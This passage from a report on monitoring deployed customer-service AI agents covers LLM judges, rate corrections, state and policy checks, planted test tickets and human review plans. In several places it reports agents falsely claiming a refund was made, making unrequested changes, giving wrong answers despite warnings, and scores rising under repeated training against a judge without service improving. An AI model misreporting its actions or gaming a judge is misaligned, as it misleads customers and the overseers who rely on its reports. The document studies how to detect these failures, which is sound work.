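These results support using judges to compare versions of an agent. Errors on individual tickets partly cancel out when averaged over many conversations, and a judge that is equally harsh on two versions can still rank them correctly. But the versions differed greatly. The first could only search a knowledge base or hand over, while later ones could track a delivery and order a card, so customers would probably have preferred the later ones regardless of what the judges measured. The live measures, ratings and closures,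 also can't show whether the judges found the failures that customers didn't notice.

### Meituan's inspection in stages

Jiang and colleagues inspect the food-delivery agent's live conversations in several steps. A large language model from outside the company judges the conversations, so the agent's model never grades itself.

1. The system fixes the set of conversations and the evidence for each one. The evidence includes the dialogue, tool calls and results, the state of the order and the applicable policy.
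2. A screening model scores how suspicious each conversation is, and notes where in the record the problem appears and whether important evidence is missing. A low rating or a request for a human can raise the score, but neither is enough to make a conversation a strong candidate.
3. The system chooses conversations for closer study. It takes the most suspicious ones, some near the screening threshold and some that scored low or belong to rare groups.
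4. An analyst model works out what the customer wanted, what the agent did or promised, and whether this broke a rule. It must link each conclusion to a specific part of the evidence.
5. A separate reviewer model challenges the analysis and decides whether the conversation is a failure, expected behavior or inconclusive. If the two conflict, the case goes back for correction.
6. A final check requires one identifiable faulty turn and a complete set of evidence. Cases that don't meet this standard never count as confirmed failures.

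The judging models are never given earlier quality labels, the name of the model that served the customer, or the experiment the conversation belonged to. Otherwise a judge might mark a conversation as bad because another system had already done so.

There is some evidence that irrelevant details can sway automated reviewers. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models grade 3,000 real transcripts of human operators before and after changing details that should not affect the grade, such as the operator's name, the level of politeness or a note about past scores. Yes-or-no verdicts flipped in 5.4% to 13.0% of comparisons, depending on the model, and in up to 16.4% when the change concerned past performance. Some of these flips may be ordinary inconsistency. Instructing the models to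 be fair helped only modestly, so removing the irrelevant information is probably safer than telling them to ignore it.

The review step can also correct an analysis. In the Meituan conversation that turned out to have been handled properly, the reviewer rejected the first analysis and accepted a revised one. That inspection took 26 minutes, and the one that confirmed the wrong-order failure took 18.5 minutes.

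Including a low-score group in the third step is particularly useful for rare cases. If the system checked only the most suspicious conversations, it would keep finding the kinds of failure the screening model already detects. Confirmed results become new examples for the screening model, so a failure found in the low-score group can improve later searches.

Meituan's reported bad-case rates are lower bounds. Jiang and colleagues have not reported a comparison with human labels, so nobody outside the company can tell how far these rates fall below the true ones. If the inspection found 60% of failures and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 1.7 times the reported one.

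Training an agent on the inspection's findings teaches it to avoid the failures that the inspection catches, but the failures it misses never enter the training data. The measured failure rate could therefore fall faster than the true one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated training against the same judge can raise scores without improving service, and they keep the test cases separate from the training cases. But the same inspection method grades both sets, so separating them can't reveal the kinds of failure that the method misses.

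### Do these results contradict Advani's?

The three studies test different abilities. Advani tested whether a judge could recognize that an entire task had failed, and he could check its answers against a database. Gupta and colleagues tested whether a judge could apply one rule the way three analysts would. Jiang and colleagues built a process for confirming failures but haven't measured how many it finds. A judge could be good at applying an address rule and poor at noticing a refund that never happened.

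Advani's comparison also gave the classifiers an advantage because they learned from labeled runs, while the judges got general instructions that nobody had tuned on examples. On Nubank's delivery-data question, the short prompt was barely better than always giving the more common answer, but optimization added 15 percentage points. Advani's judges might also have done much better on false successes if they had been tuned similarly.

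Automated reviewers' results also depend on the evidence they are given. Meituan's judges have access to the state of the order, so they can check claims against a record. Stoianov and colleagues' automated check of operators' replies found 90% of the real gaps, but it only had to compare single factual claims with source documents. Both tasks are easier than judging whether a long conversation went well.

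The obvious next experiment is to give a tuned judge the final database, ask it a narrow question about false success, and test it on runs with known outcomes. Until someone does this, firms have little reason to trust a judge's verdict on whether a ticket is resolved. They have better grounds for using judges to check specific rules, as long as they measure the judges' errors on their own tickets.

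### Correcting the rate that a judge reports

A judge's mistakes distort the measured failure rate, just as human reviewers' mistakes do. A firm can correct for this if it knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real failures that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of correct tickets that it leaves unflagged.

The flagged rate is the sum of correct and false flags:

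flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use when a medical test is imperfect:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 5% of tickets, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%. The corrected failure rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.97 − 1), or about 3.5%. Among 10,000 tickets, about 351 are failures, and the judge flags 211 of them. It also flags 289 correct tickets, for a total of 500 flags.

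The correction is very sensitive to errors in specificity when failures are rare:

| Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60% | 97% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 97% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 60% | 96% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 60% | 98% | 5.2% |
| 2% | 60% | 97% | −1.8% |

A change of one percentage point in specificity matters more here than a change of ten points in sensitivity. To measure a specificity of 97% to within one point, people would have to check about 1,100 correct tickets. The negative rate in the last row is impossible. A judge with 97% specificity should flag about 3% of tickets even if none has failed, so a flagged rate of 2% means that either the sample is off by chance or the specificity is wrong.

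The correction is useless for a judge that performs close to chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. Advani's best judge, set to flag 10% of runs, had a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of about 92.4%. An error of one percentage point in the rate at which it flags runs would shift the corrected rate by about 18 points.

A firm may also underestimate failures on rare cases if it measures the judge on common requests and assumes that the results apply everywhere. Suppose the agent fails on 15% of edge tickets, but the judge catches only 40% of those failures, compared with 60% on common requests. It would flag about 8.6% of edge tickets, including false alarms, and a correction using the 60% sensitivity would give a failure rate of 9.7%. The firm would miss about a third of the failures, and the correction would make its estimate seem justified.

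### Combining many judge scores with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need for a separate estimate of sensitivity and specificity. The judge scores every ticket, and people check a random sample of the same tickets. The firm then uses the sample to correct the judge's average:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all tickets + (human rate − judge's rate) in the sample

Suppose the judge flags 5.0% of 100,000 tickets. People check a random 1,000 of them and find failures in 4.0%, while the judge flagged 5.6% of the same 1,000. The judge's rate was 1.6 points too high in the sample, so the estimated failure rate for all the tickets is 5.0% − 1.6%, or 3.4%. This is lower than the 4.0% people found because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged tickets than the full set.

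The estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, provided that the sample is random and the human labels are correct. A poor judge does make it less precise, however. With the judge from the previous example (60% sensitivity, 97% specificity), the basic method is actually worse than ignoring the judge:

| Method, with 1,000 human labels | Standard error when the true rate is 3.5% |
| --- | --- |
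| Human labels only | 0.58 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.65 points |
| Tuned version | 0.51 points |

The tuned version gives the judge less influence. It starts from the human rate and adds only a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all tickets and its rate in the sample. Here the best fraction is about 0.4, which changes the estimate from 3.4% to about 3.8%. In practice, the firm would estimate the fraction from the labeled sample.

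The judge makes the 1,000 human labels about as informative as 1,300. The gain is modest because the judge misses many failures and more than half of its flags are false alarms. A much better judge, with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, would make the labels about as informative as 4,400.

The firm can apply the same method to edge tickets alone. At the invented firm, people might label 200 of the month's 2,000 edge tickets while the judge reads all of them. If the judge is as accurate on these tickets as on others, the tuned version would narrow the 95% margin from about 5 points to 3.8, the margin that about 340 human labels would give without the judge. If the judge is less accurate on edge tickets, the margin will shrink less, but the human labels will still keep the judge's mistakes from biasing the estimate.

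## Which monitoring detects silent failures in daily operation?

No single method detects every silent failure, because each method compares the agent's work with something different, such as the firm's database, its policy or what the customer does later. For most agents that can change records, a state check is probably the best place to start. It automatically compares every action the agent claims to have taken with the database. It can cover all tickets, but it can't catch an error that the database also contains.

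| Method | What it catches | Delay | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State check after each claimed action | A refund or card order that never happened | Seconds to a day | An action that happened but that policy forbids |
| Policy check before each action | A forbidden refund or cancellation | None | Rules that nobody has turned into code |
| Confirmation by the customer or a second system | The wrong order, address or amount | Minutes to days | Customers who confirm without reading |
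| Delayed signals joined to the original ticket | Wrong answers that customers later discover | Days to months | Customers who give up, and errors in their favor |
| Planted test tickets | A broken tool or an outdated rule | The time between tests | Situations nobody thought to test |
| Replay of past cases after a change | The return of a known failure | None, if it runs before release | New kinds of failure |
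| Alerts on shifts within a request type | A sudden change, such as more empty searches | Days to weeks | Faults present from the start |
| Human review weighted toward risky groups | Misread rules, skipped steps, missed handoffs | Days to months | Faults outside the chosen groups |

### Checks against the database and the policy

A state check starts when the agent tells a customer that it has done something. Software extracts the claim, such as a refund of $686 to a particular card, then reads the payment record and compares the amount, recipient and status. If they don't match, the software reopens the ticket or sends it to an operator. This would have caught the airline agent in Advani's example, which claimed that refund without calling the refund tool. The software should read the record again a day later, because a payment can fail after the tool reports success.

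Evidence that monitoring can detect silent failures is encouraging but limited. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested several detectors on failures that were not deliberately induced. A completion check caught all seven runs in which the agent silently stopped early. Other monitors caught only one of three fabrications, and detecting a plausible but wrong value required an outside reference.

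A firm can also start from the records, listing every one that changed during a conversation and checking whether the customer approved each change. This would catch the unrequested fraud disputes that Sierra found in its simulated bank.

State checks can fail silently too. Wu describes a backup that failed for 60 days while its diagnostic tools lacked permission to access the disk, so they returned nothing and the system recorded this as normal. A search for duplicate refunds would also find none if it had lost access to the payment table, so the software has to record searches that couldn't run separately from searches that found nothing.

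If an agent pays a refund that policy forbids, its claim still matches the database, so only a check against the policy can catch the error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small programs, called gates, that run before the agent changes a record. A gate reads the current data and tests the proposed change against one written rule, such as which reservations can be cancelled. It then allows the change or rejects it with a reason, without using a language model. The gates prevented a meaningful share of silent failures on τ²-bench's airline tasks, and the improvement held up on a separate set of runs.

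Gates enforce only the rules that someone has encoded, and they treat the data they read as correct. The replacement card sent to an old address would pass both kinds of check, since the order exists, the policy allows it and the address matches the customer's profile.

### Asking the customer or another system

The agent could catch the wrong address by writing it out in full and asking whether the customer still lives there, since she can't check a phrase like "the address on file". After the order, the card system could send its own message with the address, so she sees what the bank recorded even if the agent described it wrongly.

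The simulated phone company's low rate of false success suggests that it helps when customers can check a result, although other differences between the tests may explain the low rate. Customers also make mistakes. In the wrong-order conversation at Meituan, the customer pressed the button to confirm an order from the wrong merchant.

A courier's delivery scan or a payment processor's settlement record can confirm an outcome without relying on the customer. These sources catch a parcel that never left the warehouse or a refund that the bank rejected. They are less useful when both systems hold the same wrong data. For example, if both have a customer's old address, the scan will correctly show that the card was delivered there, and the error will go unnoticed.

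### Joining later events to the ticket

Some evidence of a silent failure arrives long after the ticket closes, when the customer writes again, the firm reverses a refund or the customer's bank reverses a card payment (a chargeback). To use this evidence, the firm has to store the ticket number with every refund, replacement and complaint. It should match repeat contacts by customer and order, across chat, email and phone, because a customer who phones about a missing card probably won't mention her earlier chat.

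The firm also has to track each ticket for the same length of time before comparing results. If it counts repeat contacts within five days, yesterday's tickets will look better than last week's because most of yesterday's customers haven't had time to return. Chargebacks can take months to arrive, so they are more useful for finding the cause of a failure than for stopping it quickly.

Joined signals, like repeat contacts alone, are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. A person still has to read the original ticket alongside the later event to decide whether the agent was wrong.

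### Tests with known answers

A planted test ticket is an invented request that the firm sends to the live agent from a test account. The firm decides the correct outcome beforehand. If the courier renames its status for missing parcels, a daily planted ticket about a missing parcel should expose the change within a day, even if no real customer reports one for weeks. The firm must exclude these tickets from its statistics and make sure they don't trigger shipments of real cards.

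Planted faults can also show whether the monitoring works. In the system that Wu studied, 67 checks ran empty code for months and reported success every time. The developers discovered this when they deliberately broke something and the new check meant to detect it raised no alarm. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a sequel to Wu's study, describes an automated observer that its developers also tested with planted faults. The observer itself produced ten silent failures during development. In one, it contaminated its own evidence file, and in two others it confidently reported that a working component had failed.

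Replay reruns real cases that the agent once got wrong, along with rare ones it got right, after each change of model, prompt or policy. Even a better model needs this, as Gupta and colleagues describe. When they moved the card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model stopped looking up customer data before it answered, because the instructions had never explicitly required this step and only GPT-4.1 had inferred it. Adding one instruction fixed the problem.

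The expected answers need updating too. Jiang and colleagues regenerate their simulated cases from the procedures whenever these change, so an agent isn't marked wrong for following a new rule. Their release test is less suited to rare failures because it averages two scores, the share of cases passed and the share without a confirmed bad case. The fifth version qualified even though its pass rate had fallen from 95.17% to 94.10%. With 559 cases, a new failure on one rare branch lowers the average by only about 0.09 points, which a small gain elsewhere can offset.

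A firm should therefore also look at every case that the old version passed and the new one fails. It has to run each case several times, since an agent doesn't always behave the same way. If a change makes the agent fail a request 30% of the time, a single replay has a 70% chance of missing the fault, and five replays have a 17% chance of missing it.

Replay helps prevent known failures from recurring, but it doesn't protect against new ones. The checks missed all 15 incidents that Wu reviewed. Once the developers had extended the checks, they would have at least largely prevented 13 of those incidents from recurring.

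### Alerts within one request type

Ordinary software alerts monitor error rates, response times and whether the service is running. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 53% of the verifiable public AI incidents it examined as silent. It points out that a system can pass all three checks while giving systematically wrong answers to one group of users. It recommends also monitoring the distribution of outputs, for example answer length, similarity to earlier answers and the age of retrieved documents. A support desk could add the share of searches that return nothing, refunds per ticket and repeat contacts.

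These measures need separate alerts for each request type. Suppose the usual repeat-contact rate is 29%, a new fault affects 50 of the invented firm's 100,000 monthly tickets, and all 50 customers write again. The firm-wide rate would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points, below its normal random variation of about 0.14 points.

If those 50 tickets all belong to a request type with 200 tickets a month, that type's rate rises from 29% to 47%, an increase of more than five times its normal variation of 3.2 points. If only 30 of the 50 customers return, the rate rises to 37%, an increase of 2.4 times the normal variation. An alert set at twice the variation would catch this smaller increase but would also raise about two false alarms a month across 100 request types. An alert set at three times the variation would rarely raise a false alarm but would miss the fault that month.

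An alert of this kind detects change, so it can't find a fault that has been there since launch. If the agent has always misapplied a rule, the resulting errors are part of the baseline.

### Why a warning may not be enough

When a check finds a fault during a conversation, either the agent or the surrounding software has to act on it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* compares these two approaches. It tests them on data searches, not customer service, but it offers the most direct evidence on this choice.

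The researchers first sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter, to 15 public research interfaces. Eleven interfaces returned a success code with a wrong or incomplete result at least once. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and counted everything, which in one case made the count 691 times too large. Li and colleagues found similar faults in the commercial services they tested.

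The main experiment used a catalog of 400 records. Agents had to report how many records met two or three conditions, while the researchers made the service ignore or misapply a condition. The service's response looked normal, so the agents had no direct sign of the fault.

The researchers detected these faults by sending extra queries. For example, if a catalog has 150 records from 2024, the number that are blue plus the number that aren't must equal 150. A service that ignores the color condition returns 150 for both queries, for a total of 300.

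They then varied what happened to a result that failed this test:

| Response to a failed result | Wrong answers | Range across seven models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| The agent receives a warning | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| The agent receives a warning and may say the count cannot be determined | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| The surrounding software withholds the count | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

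Agents noticed the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They apparently gave a number because they thought the task required one. Allowing them to abstain helped a great deal, but some models still reported the wrong count more than half the time. With a general instruction to be cautious but no check, 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

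The researchers conclude that only enforcement by the surrounding software works for every model. Their later tests of three GPT-5.6 models mostly support this. For Sol, a warning alone cut wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, and adding permission to abstain cut them to 2.3%. With both measures, Terra and Luna still gave wrong answers in 35.9% and 45.1% of runs. When the software withheld the result, no model gave wrong answers in more than 1.4% of runs. A firm whose current model heeds warnings could do without enforcement, but it might lose that protection when it changes models.

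Enforcement mostly turned wrong answers into "cannot be determined", but it also reduced correct answers on the faulty tasks from 16.4% to 2.4%. On six new kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, the method reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some of these faults kept the totals consistent. In a version with retail orders, which is closer to support work, wrong answers fell from 78.6% to 11.0%. On τ-bench, the method only tied with earlier ones. The researchers also list a check that a changed record contains the change, but they didn't test it.

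Applying the result to refunds is therefore an inference. The program around the agent would withhold "your refund is on its way" until it found the payment record, and would pass the ticket to an operator if the record didn't appear. Support desks have an advantage here because an operator can complete a refund that the agent can't.

An agent should not simply try again after a failed check, because a retry can repeat an action it has already taken. In one test, software that sent every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run. Nubank designs its action tools so that a repeated call has no further effect. Dubey's repair method returns a flagged run to the last point at which the agent was gathering facts and continues from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for an ordinary second attempt.

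### How soon would a reviewer see a new fault?

People still need to review tickets for mistakes that no automatic check covers, and which tickets they review largely determines how long a fault lasts. If a new fault affects 0.05% of the invented firm's tickets, or 50 a month, all of them edge cases, it appears in one in 2,000 tickets overall but one in 40 edge tickets.

If reviewers read 20 random tickets a day, they need 100 days on average to reach the first affected ticket. By then, about 167 customers have received the wrong answer. If they read 20 edge tickets a day instead, they reach one after about two days on average, when about three customers have received the wrong answer. The wait can be much longer than average, so for a 95% chance of finding an affected ticket, reviewers need about 300 days with random tickets and about six with edge tickets.

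But if the fault affects 50 ordinary tickets instead, reviewing edge cases will never find it. The same is true of an edge case that the firm's labels have missed. Dividing the reviews between the two groups limits this risk:

| Reviews per day | Average wait, fault in edge cases | Average wait, fault elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 random | 100 days | 100 days |
| 20 edge | 2 days | Never |
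| 15 edge and 5 random | 2.6 days | 400 days |
| 10 edge and 10 random | 4 days | 200 days |

Reviewing five random tickets a day is a weak defense against a fault this rare, but it would find a fault that affects 1% of tickets in about 20 days. It also gives every ticket some chance of selection, which the firm needs to estimate its overall failure rate.

Reviewers can also read an affected ticket without recognizing a new fault. The agent already gets 15% of edge cases wrong, so reviewers who read 20 a day find about three failures every day. The new fault adds at most 2.5 percentage points to the edge failure rate, which is well within the normal variation between months even with 600 edge reviews a month. Reviewers therefore have to record the cause of each failure so that an unfamiliar one stands out. If they recognize only 80% of failures, the average waits grow by a quarter.

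### A plan for 20 reviews a day

Suppose the firm can afford 600 reviews a month at $2 each, or $1,200. It should first use software for whatever doesn't need judgment. State checks cover every action the agent claims to have taken, and policy checks cover refunds and replacement cards. The payment and courier systems send their confirmations to the ticket record. Planted tickets run daily, and the replay set runs before every change. The review budget doesn't include the cost of building these checks.

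The firm could then divide the human reviews like this:

| Reviews per day | Source | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Random edge cases | Find new faults and estimate the edge failure rate |
| 5 | Random tickets from all closures | Find faults outside the known risky groups |
| 3 | Random selection from tickets flagged by later events, alerts or a judge | Confirm suspected failures and find their causes |
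| 2 | Random large refunds | Look for costly errors that pass the policy check |
| 1 | Old tickets with known failures | Measure how many failures the reviewers catch |

With this plan, the fault in edge cases takes about 4.4 days to reach a reviewer, or 5.5 days to be recognized if reviewers catch 80% of the failures they see. The 270 edge-case reviews each month estimate the edge-case failure rate to within about four percentage points. The 150 random reviews are too few for a useful monthly rate, so the firm should report its overall rate quarterly, using the weights for unequal sampling.

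The known failures have to look like ordinary review items, or reviewers will read them more carefully. If reviewers catch 24 of the month's 30 known failures, their estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 90%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to identify a review team that misses half of the failures.

The firm should adjust the number of reviews for each group as results come in. If reviews of large refunds find no failures for several months, some of those reviews can go to edge cases instead. Random reviews are the easiest to cut because they find the fewest failures, but without any, the firm couldn't tell whether its risky groups are still the right ones.

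### When should the agent lose the right to close a ticket?

After a single confirmed case of money sent to the wrong account, or of one customer seeing another's data, the firm should suspend the action involved. The agent can still gather the facts and draft a reply for an operator to approve. Each of these failures does too much harm for the firm to wait until it has a reliable failure rate.

For less serious errors, whether to hand a ticket to an operator depends on the operator's cost. Suppose a handoff costs $5 more than letting the agent close the ticket, and a silent failure costs the firm $50. If operators never made mistakes, a handoff would pay for itself whenever the agent's failure rate exceeded 10%. If operators fail on 5% of the same tickets, the handoff prevents fewer failures, and the break-even rate rises to 15%.

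The firm should compare this threshold with the confidence interval, not just the observed rate. If the 270 edge reviews contain 40 failures, the interval is about 11% to 20%. If the threshold is 10%, the whole interval is above it and the firm should restrict the agent. If the threshold is 15%, the interval includes it, so the result is inconclusive and more reviews of the riskiest request types would help. Reviewers could also check some tickets that operators closed, since the decision depends on the operator error rate, which few firms seem to have measured.

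A restriction should cover as few requests as possible. In the earlier example, one outdated rule about replacement cards for customers who had moved caused 240 of the firm's 300 edge failures. Handing just those requests to human staff would remove most of the failures, while the agent kept closing other edge cases. The firm's own software can check whether a customer requesting a replacement card has moved, so the agent doesn't have to recognize that the case is difficult.

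After an editor fixes the rule, operators check the agent's drafts for these requests until it has produced enough correct ones in a row to handle the requests alone again. These checks also produce reviewed cases. Thirty correct drafts in a row put the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at about 10%, and 60 put it at about 5%. If the firm changes the agent again during this trial, it has to restart the count.

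### How does this compare with published practice?

Meituan's staged inspection splits its capacity in a similar way. The conversations it picks because they scored low or belong to rare groups partly serve the purpose of the plan's random reviews. Jiang and colleagues reject purely random selection because it would use expensive analysis on uninformative conversations. But a firm that wants to estimate its failure rate still needs a weighted random sample, since Meituan's figure is only a lower bound.

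Jiang and colleagues also look for the cause of a confirmed failure before changing anything. The cause may be the model, a written procedure, a tool, the judge or the infrastructure, and only failures caused by the model become training data. The invented firm needs the same step, because retraining an agent to work around a broken order search would leave the search broken. At Meituan, a new version must also perform acceptably alongside the existing agent in live service, and a person approves each release.

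Nubank starts new versions on 1% to 5% of traffic and monitors customer ratings, the self-service rate, handoffs and errors. This limits the harm from a bad release but is a weak test for rare silent failures. At 1% of the invented firm's traffic, a new version would handle about 20 edge tickets a month, and the fault described above would affect one ticket every two months on average. The firm would need replay and planted tickets to find the fault before a wider release. Nubank's agents hand over individual conversations, but under the plan the firm can also withdraw a whole request type from the agent when it is confidently wrong.

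Official guidance is less detailed. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) proposes categories of monitoring and describes gaps and open questions. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on a literature review and three workshops with practitioners that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. Practitioners quoted in the report repeatedly called for guidance on monitoring methods. The review quotas and thresholds in this plan are based on the invented firm's costs and failure rates, so another firm would have to calculate its own.
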